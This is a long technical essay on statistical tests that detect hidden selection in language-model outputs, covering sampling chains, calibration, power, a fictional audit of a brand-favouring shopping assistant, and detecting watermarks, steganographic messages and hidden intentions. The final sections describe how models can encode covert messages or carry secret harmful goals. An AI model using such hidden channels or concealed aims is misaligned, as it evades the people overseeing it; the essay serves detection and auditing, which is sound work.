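A tester often wants the alternatives to match the original in some respects. For example, alternative programs might have to compile and pass the same public tests, and alternative summaries might have to state the same ten facts. Otherwise an output could stand out merely because it is correct.

Rejection sampling handles such conditions exactly. The tester draws complete outputs from the model and discards those that fail, and the remaining outputs follow the model's distribution restricted to valid outputs. This can take many draws when valid outputs are rare. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* describes a task in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to write test files for a database program in a prescribed grammar. Only 2 of 500 outputs were valid. At that rate, 99 valid alternatives would take about 25,000 draws. *Constrained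 Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) uses information about prefixes to make the method more efficient while keeping it exact.

A faster approach is to block every token that would immediately break the rules and rescale the probabilities of the rest. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) treats this approach as biased, unlike rejection sampling. For example, suppose a model begins with A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and only 1% of its continuations after A are valid, while all of its continuations after B are. Outputs beginning with A then make up 0.009/0.109, or about 8%, of the model's valid outputs. But blocking doesn't account for whether later tokens will break the rules, so if no token is blocked at the first step, 90% of the resulting outputs begin with A.

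However, if the original system blocks tokens in this way, the distorted distribution is the correct reference, because the alternatives have to come from the process that would have produced an output without hidden selection.

Local chains are useful when valid outputs are rare. The original already meets the conditions, so a walk that starts from it and rejects invalid moves doesn't require finding a valid output from scratch. Valid maps were also rare in Pennsylvania, where a random assignment of precincts would almost never have been legal.

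The conditions must not single out the original. "Contains these ten facts" is acceptable if the tester would have applied the same rule to any other summary with those ten facts. "At least 90% similar to the original" makes the outputs no longer exchangeable, because it centres the set on the original, and an alternative near the edge would have had a different set of neighbours if it had been the original.

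### Reversible chains on text

A chain is reversible with respect to a distribution π if, for any two texts x and y,

π(x) × P(x → y) = π(y) × P(y → x),

where P(x → y) is the probability that the next step goes from x to y. The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, developed in the 1950s and generalised in 1970, turns almost any method of proposing changes into such a chain. If the method proposes y from x with probability q(y | x), the chain accepts the move with probability

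min{1, π(y) q(x | y) / (π(x) q(y | x))}

and otherwise stays at x. Only the ratio of π(y) to π(x) matters, so the tester never has to add up the probabilities of all valid texts.

A convenient proposal for language models is suffix resampling, which keeps the start of a text and has the model generate the rest again. *QUEST* (Faria, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to find varied, high-quality translations, using a version that favours texts with high quality ratings. A tester who only wants neutral alternatives can leave out the ratings, which makes the acceptance rule very simple.

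Suppose that text x has n tokens and the chain chooses a cut uniformly among its n positions. The part before the cut is h, the old ending is a, and the model proposes a new ending b. The new text, y, has n′ tokens. If p is the model's distribution, the flow of probability from x to y through this cut is

p(h) p(a | h) × (1/n) × p(b | h),

and the flow back is

p(h) p(b | h) × (1/n′) × p(a | h).

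The two differ only in their length factors. Accepting the proposal with probability min{1, n/n′} makes them equal. A move from 100 tokens to 200 is accepted half the time, and a move from 200 to 100 is always accepted.

If the tester leaves out this correction, the chain is still reversible, but it preserves a distribution in which each text's weight is multiplied by its length. The chain will then drift towards long texts, and originals produced without hidden selection will look unusually short. The tester doesn't need the correction if the cut comes from a fixed list of positions or all the texts have the same length.

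The rule doesn't use the model's probabilities. *Sample, Don't Search* points out that suffix resampling therefore works with a commercial model that returns only text, as long as the model can continue a given beginning. If a different model writes the new endings, the tester needs token probabilities from both models to calculate the acceptance probability.

Physicists use essentially the same method, called transition path sampling, to study rare events in moving systems. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, used it to estimate how often a small model trained on children's stories would continue a story about a rhinoceros with text that was very hard to read. They biased the chain towards high or low readability scores by varying amounts, then corrected for the bias mathematically. When each method generated about 400 million tokens,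 theirs could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than direct sampling could. Some of the hardest texts to read were long repetitions of "ru", to which the model nevertheless gave a high probability.

This could help a tester whose output scores higher than every fresh sample, since M direct samples cannot give a p-value below 1/(M + 1). But the resulting estimate has no proven error bound, and Dorman and colleagues found that some of their estimates for the rarest texts might change substantially with longer runs.

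In their general formula for transition path sampling, the earliest cut comes after the first token, so that token never changes. This would bias an estimate for the whole distribution, but it only reduces the power of an outlier test, because the test's bounds hold even if the chain can't reach every text.

*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* combines suffix resampling with a grammar. Its sampler blocks invalid tokens as it generates each new ending, which guarantees a valid text, and uses the Metropolis-Hastings rule to correct the distortion this blocking causes. This requires the model's token probabilities. The cut point can be chosen uniformly or with a preference for places where the model was uncertain. With such a preference, the probability of choosing a given cut depends on the text, so that probability must appear in the acceptance formula, as the length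 factor did above.

Other chains change one token at a time. *BayesPrompt* (2026) uses single-token replacements, with a factor of 1/n for choosing one of n positions, and insertions, with a factor of 1/(n + 1) for choosing one of n + 1 gaps. Such small steps can leave a chain stuck. *A Block Metropolis-Hastings Sampler for Controllable Energy-based Text Generation* (Forristal, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of turning "How are you?" into "How art thou?". A chain that changes one word at a time must pass through "How art you?", which it will probably reject. A stuck chain doesn't invalidate an outlier test, but it compares the original mostly with copies of itself.

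Temperature can also cause a chain to preserve the wrong distribution. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities of the possible next tokens and rescales them at every step. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) shows that this differs from squaring the probability of each complete text. In its example, the two-letter texts ab, ba and bb have relative weights of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.25. Squaring these weights favours a as the first letter, by 0.160 to 0.125, but sampling at temperature 0.5 favours b, by 0.250 to 0.160. The tester can avoid this mistake by having the original system write the new endings at its usual temperature and correcting only for length.

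### Why paraphrasing is not enough

An easier way to make alternatives is to ask a language model to rephrase the text, then rephrase the result, and so on. This random walk is usually not reversible.

In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had several models do this for 50 rounds. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token. It turned "We begin with a prologue" into "The story commences with a prologue", then into "The narrative begins with a prologue", and alternated between these two rewrites from then on.

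If the test score counts uses of "we", the original outranks every later version, even though nobody selected it. After 1,000 steps the √(2ε) formula would give p ≈ 0.045, and a longer run could make p arbitrarily small. The bounds on false alarms fail because they require the chain to leave the reference distribution unchanged, and this chain moves probability from ordinary sentences to the wordings the paraphraser tends to produce.

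Choosing tokens at random delays the repetition but doesn't make the chain reversible. Geng and colleagues note that such chains aren't guaranteed to converge to a single long-run distribution. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that paraphrasing settled into short cycles over 15 rounds across many models and text lengths, and that alternating between prompts or models only slightly disrupted the cycles. Even if a paraphrasing chain has a stationary distribution, there is no reason to expect innocent originals to come from it.

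Asking the model for edits that it could undo doesn't solve the problem. Deng, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization*, prompted a model to "mutate" training problems by invertible operations. They point out that the existence of a reverse edit doesn't make it as probable as the forward edit. An exact chain would need the factor

π(y) K(x | y) / (π(x) K(y | x)),

where K(y | x) is the probability that the prompted model rewrites x as y. They left this factor out because they considered it intractable. That was a reasonable choice for collecting training problems, but an outlier test without the factor has no proven limit on false alarms.

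The tester can compute the factor if the paraphraser's token probabilities are available, by giving it the new text and calculating how likely it would be to produce exactly the old one. Forristal and colleagues built such a chain with the model Flan-T5-XXL, but the model often returned the sentence unchanged, which slowed the chain down. They therefore replaced the probability of rewriting the new sentence as the old one with the probability of leaving the old one unchanged. This worked well for changing a text's style, but they acknowledge that it gives up the strict guarantee. The problem also occurs outside paraphrasing. *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (2023) proves that some earlier text samplers converge to a different distribution from the one intended.

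For long passages, the exact correction may make the chain reject almost every proposed text. If each of 200 tokens is 10% less probable under the reverse proposal, the ratio K(x | y)/K(y | x) is 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The chain will then almost never accept the new text unless it is much more probable under π. The test's guarantee still holds, but the test has practically no power. Paraphrasing one sentence at a time makes the ratio less extreme.

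### The cost of a slightly wrong reference model

Outsiders often have only an approximation of the model that wrote the output. A common measure of the approximation's error is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two models assign to the same text, for texts drawn from one of them. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

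Divergences add up over the tokens of a text. If the average is 0.001 nats per token, a 200-token text has a divergence of 0.2 nats. Pinsker's inequality then limits the total variation distance between the two models' distributions over whole texts:

δ ≤ √(0.2/2) ≈ 0.32.

Since δ is added to every bound on false alarms, a nominal p-value of 0.01 only supports a false-alarm bound of 0.33. To guarantee a δ of at most 0.01 in this way, the tester would need a divergence of at most a millionth of a nat per token.

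The inequality gives only an upper limit, but the true distance could be close to it. If many small differences accumulate roughly independently, a divergence of 0.2 nats corresponds to a distance of about 0.25. The actual increase in false alarms also depends on the test score. If the score is mostly unrelated to how the models differ, the increase may be tiny, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

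Using the correct weights doesn't guarantee the correct distribution. Developers commonly use one program to generate text during training and another to calculate the updates. According to *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the two programs assign different probabilities to the same token even when they load identical weights, because they differ in low-level code, the order of additions and numerical precision. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) reduced the gap by switching to a more precise 16-bit number format. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) eliminated it by making both programs perform the same calculations in the same order, which a tester can't do without access to the original software.

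Some tests may be insensitive to such errors. *DiFR* (2025) discusses an existing rank-based test that checks whether a provider is running the model it advertises, using 100 reference outputs per prompt. The test couldn't reliably distinguish a model compressed to 8-bit numbers from the uncompressed version. That is a weakness for detecting compression, but it suggests that a slightly wrong reference model won't always cause false alarms in a test for hidden selection.

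*DiFR* proposes a more sensitive check for cases where the provider shares its random seed, the number that determines all the random choices in sampling. A verifier who reruns the model with the same seed should get almost the same text, and more than 98% of tokens matched. But a provider could try sixteen seeds and release the output it preferred, and a verifier given that seed would still reproduce the output. The check therefore rules out this selection only if the provider commits to a seed before generating anything.

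### Calibrating on clean outputs

A more practical remedy for a wrong reference model is to run the procedure on outputs known to be free of hidden selection. The tester collects n of these clean outputs and tests each one the same way as the suspect output, with the same reference model and number of alternatives. The tester then applies the rank formula to all the results, including the suspect output's, with the n clean outputs in place of the M alternatives. The result for each output can be its nominal p-value, for example.

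If the reference model makes innocent outputs look extreme, it does the same to the clean outputs, and the ranking accounts for this. The procedure doesn't need a reversible chain. A tester could paraphrase each output 99 times, subtract the paraphrases' average score from the output's own score, and compare these differences across outputs. Any bias in the paraphraser would affect every output in the same way.

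This is valid if the suspect output would, without hidden selection, be exchangeable with the clean ones. In practice, all the outputs should come from the same model version and settings, and from prompts of the same kind and difficulty. Clean answers to easy questions are a poor standard for a suspect answer to a hard one. The tester can partly check the clean outputs by calibrating on half of them and testing the other half, but this can't show that the suspect output is exchangeable with them.

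Labelling mistakes usually make the test too cautious. If 5 of 99 supposedly clean outputs were selected, and their results are more extreme than the suspect's, the p-value can't be lower than 0.06. Calibration also requires generating many alternatives. With 99 alternatives for each of the 99 clean outputs and the suspect, the total is 9,900.

The test is most convincing for selection after sampling, because the tester can generate clean outputs by sampling from the suspect model and keeping every output. If the objective was trained into the weights, the clean outputs would have to come from a version of the same model trained without that objective. Such a version may not exist, and outputs from any other model would also reflect ordinary differences between models.

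### How much to change

Alternatives can reveal selection only in features that vary among them. Suppose a model hides a message by choosing one of sixteen outlines for an essay. If the tester only rewords sentences, every alternative keeps the same outline and carries the same message, so they all tie with the original and the p-value is 1. Similarly, renaming the variables in a program can't reveal selection in the choice of algorithm.

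The fixed-beginning test has the same limitation, because it can't detect a choice made entirely in the prefix. Karan and Du discuss "pivotal tokens", a few tokens that strongly influence whether the whole answer is right. If the cut comes after such a token, most of the fresh endings may have the same outcome as the original. Suffix resampling can change early choices, but only slowly, because with a uniform cut in a 200-token text, only one proposal in twenty changes anything in the first ten tokens.

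Larger changes are not always better. Suppose the score is the sum of two independent, normally distributed parts, with three quarters of its variance coming from the plan and one quarter from the wording. The table shows how far above average the best of sixteen would be, measured in standard deviations of the alternatives' scores.

| How the selection happened | Alternatives with new wording only | Entirely new outputs |
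|---|---|---|
| Best of 16 complete outputs | 0.88 | 1.77 |
| Best of 16 wordings of one plan | 1.77 | 0.88 |

A test that changes only the wording misses most of the effect of choosing among complete outputs. Using entirely new outputs as alternatives makes a choice of wording hard to detect, because their plans vary too. A tester who doesn't know where the selection happened can run both tests and double the smaller p-value.

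## Choosing what to measure and how many outputs to test

Once the tester has a fair set of alternatives, any test score fixed in advance gives a valid p-value, even a count of the letter "e", but most scores have no power. If a company releases the answer that most favours its product, that answer will have an ordinary number of e's, so a test at the 5% level will flag it about 5% of the time, no more often than an unselected answer.

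Chikina and colleagues wanted a score for Pennsylvania that would differ greatly between gerrymandered and typical maps and would respond to small changes, since a short walk makes only small changes. Neither of their scores was ideal on both counts. The variance responds quickly, but a map can have a high variance without favouring either party, so a rigged map needs an especially high variance to stand out. The mean-minus-median score is closely tied to partisan advantage but changes slowly, because the mean hardly moves and at first only changes to the two middle districts out of 18 can shift the median much.

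Scores for text involve the same compromise. A general measure of positive tone changes with almost every rewording but is only loosely related to whether an answer promotes a product. A score for whether the answer recommends the product measures exactly what the tester cares about, but most rewordings don't change it.

### The North Carolina power study

*Empirical Power Analysis of a Statistical Test to Quantify Gerrymandering* (Clark, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the choice matters in practice by drawing deliberately gerrymandered maps of North Carolina and checking how often the test detected them.

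Clark and colleagues produced the biased maps with two methods that repeatedly merged two neighbouring districts and divided them again. One method, hill climbing, always accepted a more biased map and sometimes accepted a less biased one. The other, called short bursts, took five random steps, kept the most biased of the five maps and started again from that map. This resembles best-of-5 selection repeated thousands of times. They produced biased maps for each party, using votes from the 2012 and 2016 presidential elections and five measures of bias.

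They then drew 100 maps at random from each biased collection and tested each map with the score that had guided its construction. They used the 2019 multi-path version of the test, with 32 independent paths of 200,000 steps each. A path counted against a map if the map scored strictly higher than over 99.9% of the later maps on that path. Under their formula with α = 0.05, the test flags a map only if at least 16 of the 32 paths count against it.

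| Score | What it measures | Share of biased maps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan Gini | Difference between the seats each party would win with the same vote share, averaged over all vote shares | 0.98 |
| Efficiency gap | Difference between the parties' wasted votes | 0.76 |
| Mean-median | Gap between a party's average and median district vote share | 0.62 |
| Safe seats | Number of seats a party is very unlikely to lose | 0.10 |
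| Partisan bias | Seats beyond half that a party would win with half the vote | 0.005 |

Average power did not differ significantly between maps that favoured Democrats (0.52) and maps that favoured Republicans (0.49), or between election years. In one set of maps, shortening the paths from 200,000 steps to 10,000 barely affected power. However, requiring a much more extreme rank on each path often reduced the power to almost nothing.

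When Clark and colleagues tested neutral maps, the false alarm rate was zero for every score except the efficiency gap, where it was 2%, so a generous threshold elsewhere doesn't explain the low figures. If anything, the test was too strict. The exact binomial version of the same theorem would have required only 11 of 32 paths, so it could have flagged more of the biased maps at the same nominal level.

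Clark and colleagues suggest that safe seats and partisan bias did badly because they can take only a few values. North Carolina had 13 districts, so a map can have from 0 to 13 safe seats, and moving one precinct rarely changes the number. A map drawn to have ten safe seats may still have ten after thousands of moves. Those maps all tie with the original. The test requires a strictly higher score, so 200 ties on a path are enough to stop that path from counting.

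This is probably most of the explanation, though the efficiency gap would also be coarse under the formula they print, which depends only on the statewide vote share and the number of seats won. Counting wasted votes district by district gives a finer score, and their program may have done that. They also caution that their maps are much more biased than real gerrymanders, so a power of 0.98 on these maps does not predict the power on a real one. A power of 0.005 is still a serious warning, because such extreme bias should be easier to detect.

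### Scores that are too coarse or too fine

Pass/fail is the coarsest possible score. Suppose 40% of the programs a model ordinarily writes pass a test. A program that passes ties with about 40% of its alternatives, so its p-value is about 0.4, no matter how many programs someone discarded before choosing it. A single pass can be significant at the 5% level only if fewer than about 5% of ordinary programs pass.

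Testing many outputs together helps, but each output provides limited evidence. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two equally likely outcomes, one preferred to the other. As N grows, best-of-N selection delivers the preferred outcome almost every time, but this at most doubles that outcome's original probability of one half. Ten outputs would therefore give a likelihood ratio of at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, even if the selector chose from a million candidates each time.

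A score can also be too fine to work with a small sample. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared ways to tell from samples whether a company is serving the language model it advertises. A test that only records whether each answer passes an automatic check can't distinguish two models with the same pass rate. A test that checks whether two answers are identical would reveal any difference between the models given unlimited data, but a small sample may contain no identical answers. The best method they tried counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. With an average of 10 samples for each of 25 prompts, its median power was 77.4% against models that had been compressed or watermarked (altered so that their text carries a detectable statistical mark).

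A tester can reduce ties by replacing a pass-or-fail score with a graded one, such as the share of tests a program passes or the size of its numerical errors. Breaking any remaining ties at random makes the p-value exactly uniform under the null hypothesis, so ties no longer push the combined result of many tests towards "not significant".

The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) may be the published method closest to those described here. It also checks whether a provider is serving the advertised model. The auditor sends the provider 100 different prompts, once each, and generates 100 reference answers per prompt from their own copy of the model. They then rank each of the provider's answers among the reference answers to the same prompt, breaking ties at random. If the models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly,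 and a standard test measures how far they depart from that.

Zhu and colleagues chose a score by comparing five candidates on pairs of models they knew to be different. The best was log-rank, which is the average logarithm of each token's position in the model's list of likely next tokens. A tester who suspects hidden selection can do the same by deliberately selecting some outputs, finding which score best detects them, and only then testing the suspect output. This requires no statistical correction, because the suspect output wasn't used to choose the score.

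Their results also show why each answer should be compared with answers to the same prompt. A rival test used the same log-rank scores and the same number of answers, but pooled the scores from all the prompts. In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues replaced a varying share of answers, from none to all, with answers from a 4-bit compressed version of Gemma-2-9b-it. Averaged over these shares, the power was 0.39 when they ranked answers within each prompt and 0.02 when they pooled the scores. Some prompts lead to much more predictable text than others, and these differences can hide the small effect of compression when scores are pooled.

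### The best score when both hypotheses are known

If the tester knows exactly how outputs are distributed with and without selection, the likelihood ratio is the best test score, as it is for e-values. No other test with the same false alarm rate has more power, a result known as the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which Dombowsky and colleagues cite.

A test at the 5% level can flag any set of outputs whose total probability under the null hypothesis of no selection is at most 5%. Adding an output to this set uses up part of the 5% equal to the output's probability without selection, and raises the test's power by its probability with selection. The tester therefore gets the most power by flagging the outputs with the highest ratio of probability with selection to probability without it, until the 5% is used up.

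For best-of-N selection, the likelihood ratio for a single output is N × uᴺ⁻¹, where u is the share of ordinary outputs that score lower on the hidden objective. This ratio rises with u for every N above 1, so ranking outputs by the hidden objective itself gives the most powerful test. For several independent outputs, the combined ratio rises with the product of their u values, so the most powerful test is to multiply these values and check whether the product is surprisingly large. The tester doesn't need to know N in either case.

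The tester seldom knows the hidden objective precisely, but can still use the lemma as a guide and aim for a score that orders outputs as closely as possible to the way the selector did. A tester who suspects a particular covert code can sometimes calculate the likelihood ratio directly.

### How many outputs it takes

A selected output falls outside the top 1% of ordinary outputs only if all N candidates do. The chance that it falls in the top 1% is therefore 1 − 0.99ᴺ, or about 2% for N = 2. A test at the 1% level therefore rarely detects a single output chosen from two candidates, even if it scores outputs by exactly the criterion used to select them.

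To work out how quickly evidence builds up over several outputs, it helps to take the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, because logarithms add. For one selected output the logarithm is ln N + (N − 1) ln u. Under best-of-N selection, u has the density N × uᴺ⁻¹ and the average of ln u is −1/N. The average evidence per output is therefore

ln N − (N − 1)/N nats.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same formula from the same density. The last column of the table shows how many outputs the tester needs for the expected total to reach ln 1,000 (about 6.9 nats), or a likelihood ratio of 1,000.

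| N | Chance of landing in the top 1% | Chance of landing in the top 10% | Average evidence per output, in nats | Outputs needed for a ratio of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 19% | 0.19 | 36 |
| 3 | 3% | 27% | 0.43 | 16 |
| 16 | 15% | 81% | 1.84 | 4 |
| 100 | 63% | over 99% | 3.62 | 2 |

These are averages, and individual results vary widely. With 36 outputs from best-of-2 selection, the likelihood ratio exceeds 20 about 90% of the time and 1,000 about 53% of the time. A tester who only wants to reject at a fixed level does better with an ordinary p-value for the product of the u values, which gives a test at the 1% level about 96% power with the same 36 outputs.

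The formula assumes that no two outputs have the same score. Beirami and colleagues prove that, in general, it gives only an upper limit on how far best-of-N selection moves the model's output distribution. They also prove that the true value is lower than this limit by at most 2N(N − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely output. If N = 16 and the most likely output has a probability of one in a million, the difference is less than 0.0005 nats. For one-word answers the difference can be large, as the example with two outcomes shows.

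### When the score is only partly right

These numbers assume that the tester measures the same quantity the selector maximised. If the two quantities are instead jointly normal with correlation r, selection shifts the tester's score by only r times as much as it shifts the hidden objective. When selection is weak, the evidence is roughly proportional to the square of the shift, so the number of outputs needed grows roughly as 1/r².

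Best-of-2 selection allows a more exact calculation. A tester whose score matches the one used for selection needs 36 outputs to reach an expected ratio of 1,000. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.7, the tester needs about 80 outputs, rising to about 170 at 0.5 and about 480 at 0.3. An imperfect score also weakens the test when selection is stronger. The best of 16 outputs lands in the top 5% on a matching score 56% of the time, but only about 20% of the time on a score with a correlation of 0.5.

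Alternatives that stay too close to the original have a similar effect. In Howes's normal-distribution example for the parallel test, the signal shrinks by a factor of √(1 − c²), where c is the correlation between the original and the hub. To compensate, the test needs 1/(1 − c²) times as many outputs, which is a third more when c is 0.5 and more than five times as many when c is 0.9. Generating completely new alternatives is often easier than collecting five times as many suspect outputs.

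### Trying several scores

A tester who is unsure of the objective will want to try several scores. The simple correction is to multiply the smallest p-value by the number of scores, but this makes detection much harder when there is only one output. With ten scores and a 5% level, at least one p-value has to be 0.005 or lower, which requires at least 199 alternatives instead of 19. If only one of the ten scores tracks the objective, and tracks it perfectly, the chance of detecting best-of-16 selection falls from 56% to about 8%.

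The same correction matters much less when there are many outputs. A factor of ten amounts to ln 10, or 2.3 nats, and under best-of-3 selection five or six more outputs provide that much evidence. It is therefore usually better to test more outputs with several reasonable scores than to rely on one guess about which score to use.

The tester can often reduce the penalty further, because many scores overlap and multiplying the p-value by ten overcorrects when the ten scores mostly agree. Instead, the tester can find the best rank each item achieves on any of the ten scores, including the original and the alternatives, and compute the p-value by comparing the original's best rank with the alternatives' best ranks. This is valid because it treats every item the same way, so the items remain exchangeable. The method adds no penalty if the ten scores are identical and about the same penalty as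 multiplying by ten if they are unrelated.

The tester can also average e-values across scores. If one of ten scores gives an e-value of 200 and the other nine each give 1, the average is 20.9, which is enough to reject at the 5% level.

A tester can also set aside some data for exploration. Chikina and colleagues suggest running a few paths to choose the settings of their 2019 test, then discarding those paths and starting again. Similarly, someone with 60 suspect answers could use 20 to find the most revealing score, but must calculate the final p-value from only the other 40.

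### An invented audit

In a fictional example, a vendor sells a shopping assistant and says that its answers are plain samples from a specific open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). The vendor has published the prompt and sampling settings. An auditor suspects that the assistant favours one brand of running shoe.

1. *Questions.* The auditor writes 60 ordinary questions for which the brand is one of several sensible answers, such as which shoes suit a first marathon. Each question goes to the assistant once, in a separate session. Questions that look like normal traffic make it harder for a dishonest vendor to recognise the audit and behave well for its duration, which is also why Zhu and colleagues use everyday prompts.
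2. *Alternatives.* The auditor runs the open-weight model with the published settings and generates 99 answers to each question, or 5,940 in all.
3. *Score.* Counting mentions of the brand would produce too many ties at zero. Instead, a separate language model rates from 0 to 100 how strongly each answer would steer a reader towards the brand. It sees the answers in random order and doesn't know which one came from the vendor. The auditor breaks any ties at random.
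4. *Decision rule.* The auditor will count how many of the vendor's 60 answers rank in the top tenth of their own list of 100. If the vendor is telling the truth, each answer has a 10% chance of doing so, and the expected count is 6. Since the chance of 13 or more is only 0.6%, the auditor decides in advance to reject the vendor's claim at 13.

Before sending any questions, the auditor checks whether the plan has enough power. If the vendor releases the best of three answers, an answer lands in the top tenth with probability 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, and the count reaches 13 about 86% of the time. If the vendor releases the better of two, the power is only 35%. The auditor accepts this but would need more questions if best-of-two selection were the main concern.

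The count is 15. If the vendor's claim were true, the probability of a count of 15 or more would be about 0.0007, so the auditor rejects the claim.

The result also gives a rough idea of how strong the selection was. The expected count is 11.4 under best-of-2 selection, 16.3 under best-of-3 and 20.6 under best-of-4. The observed 15 fits best-of-3 most closely, but the other two remain plausible. A count of 15 is 1.8 times as probable under best-of-3 as under best-of-2, 3.2 times as probable as under best-of-4, and about 240 times as probable as under plain sampling.

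The vendor could instead favor the brand by leaving most answers alone and inserting a strong recommendation into one in six. That would also put about 15 answers in the top tenth of their lists, but only about 35 of the 60 would rank in the upper half, compared with 52 or 53 under best-of-3 selection. The auditor finds 50 in the upper half, which supports the best-of-3 explanation.

This second count shows that the original plan was far from ideal. If the vendor's claim were true, the chance of 50 or more answers in the upper half would be less than one in ten million. Best-of-3 selection affects the whole range of ranks, so counting only the top tenth uses about 27% of the available evidence, while counting the upper half uses about 73%. Multiplying the u values would have used all of it. The auditor still reports 0.0007 because it comes from the planned test.

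### Ruling out innocent explanations

The auditor can conclude from the p-value that the vendor's answers probably aren't plain samples from the model with the published settings. This can happen for many harmless reasons. Companies may compress a model to save money, add a watermark or make mistakes in the sampling software. Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that the answers from 11 of them had a different distribution from those produced by the weights Meta released.

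A missing space can cause a false alarm. When Zhu and colleagues tested a Mistral model served by Hugging Face, a rival test based on matching characters flagged the model every time. The service was omitting the space at the start of each answer, and once they restored it, the test flagged the model only 21% of the time. The auditor therefore removes formatting differences before scoring the answers, then makes several further checks.

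First, the auditor generates 60 more answers with the downloaded model and runs them through the whole procedure as if they had come from the vendor. Seven fall in the top tenth, close to the expected 6, so there is no sign of a fault in the scoring or the software.

The auditor then scores the vendor's original answers for two rival brands. If the assistant simply named more products than the downloaded model, the rivals would probably benefit too. Their counts are 4 and 5, so the effect seems specific to one brand.

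A third check uses questions unrelated to shopping, with the log-rank as the score. The ranks are spread evenly, so there is no sign that the vendor is serving a different model. This is limited evidence, because Zhu and colleagues' test had almost no power against some models compressed to 8-bit numbers. Still, compression would be unlikely to leave general text almost unchanged while strongly favouring one brand of shoe.

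The vendor may also have added an instruction that it forgot to publish. The auditor tries several plausible ones and generates new alternatives with each. An instruction to name specific products makes the biggest difference, reducing the count from 15 to 13 and raising the p-value to 0.006. The auditor reports this p-value alongside the original.

The most awkward possibility is that the vendor does choose among several answers, but chooses the most helpful, and helpful answers tend to mention well-known brands. If helpfulness and the brand score had a correlation of 0.5, the vendor would need to choose each answer from about seven candidates to put 15 of the 60 answers in the top tenth for the brand score. About 31 of the 60 would then be in the top tenth for helpfulness, but the auditor scores them and finds only 7. This explanation therefore fails, at least for that measure of helpfulness.

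The auditor can now report that the answers are not plain samples under any of the settings tried, and that they favour the brand about as strongly as choosing the best of three would. The vendor may not be choosing among three answers, however. The alternatives come from the original open-weight model, so extra training that made the vendor's model slightly more likely to favour the brand could produce similar ranks. The vendor's logs could show which happened, but the probability that anyone intended the favouritism also depends on how common it is among vendors.

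## Testing for hidden messages

A sender can hide a message by choosing, from several equally natural outputs, one that the receiver will decode as intended, as in the earlier example of a summary with sixteen possible wordings. The chosen output need not look odd.

A tester who has the key (the secret that determines the decoding rule) can decode the output and compute an exact p-value. One who has only a guess about the content can compare how probable the text is under two explanations. One who has neither faces a mathematical limit that only information from outside the text can overcome.

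### Testing with the key

Watermark detection is the most familiar case. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, describe a watermark as a hidden message that usually carries a single bit, which records whether the mark is present. A tester who has the key can get an exact p-value by varying the key instead of the text, so the test needs no model of ordinary text.

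1. Under the null hypothesis, the text's author did not use the key. If the key is random, it is therefore independent of the text.
2. The tester draws M new keys in the same random way and scores the same text with each one, for example by how strongly the text appears to carry the mark.
3. Given the text, the real key and the M new keys are independent draws from one distribution. They are exchangeable, so the ordinary rank formula gives a valid p-value.

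If the real key scores higher than 9,999 new keys, p = 0.0001. This holds no matter who wrote the text, so the tester doesn't need a reference model and the extra error term δ disappears.

A common shortcut is to count the places where the text agrees with the key and treat them as independent coin tosses. Agreement at 120 of 200 places would then have a p-value of about 0.003. But if the text repeats a phrase ten times, one chance agreement may count ten times, and the p-value will be too small. Comparing the result with those from new keys avoids this problem because the phrase repeats under every key.

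Longer messages are also harder to test for, because innocent texts decode to something too. If a summary's wording can point to any of sixteen items, every summary points to one of them. The decoded item is evidence only if the tester knows in advance which item the sender would want to indicate. An innocent summary then matches that item with probability 1/16, and five independent innocent summaries all match about one time in a million.

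Hidden messages can also hold much more information than watermarks in the same amount of text. According to Rinberg and colleagues, watermarks that must survive editing carry at most about one bit per block of text, and each block needs roughly 128 bits of entropy (a measure of how much random choice went into it). Steganography that assumes the text will arrive unchanged can carry almost as many bits as the text has entropy.

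### Testing with a guess about the content

A tester without the key may still have a guess about what an output hides. If the tester could describe both the suspected source and the innocent one exactly, the likelihood ratio between them would be the most powerful test score. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) tested whether rough descriptions are good enough.

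The experiment builds on a phenomenon called subliminal learning. In earlier work, researchers told a model to love owls and asked it to write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists came to prefer owls too, so the lists must have contained some trace of the instruction, although nobody could see it.

Amram gave similar hidden instructions to Olmo 3 7B Instruct, a small open-weight assistant. Amram then calculated the probability of each output twice with the corresponding base model, which has not had the extra training that produces an assistant. The output was placed once after a short description of an assistant that loves owls and once after a description of one that loves trains. The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. To combine several outputs, Amram added their scores. The method needs no labelled examples.

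A second set of instructions gave the model either "a secret desire to inflict harm upon the user" or a desire to become the user's closest friend. It also told the model that it had no opportunity to act on this desire, so it should be helpful and honest. The model answered 300 everyday dilemmas, such as what to do after receiving too much change. Word filters and a judge model removed any answer that seemed suspicious.

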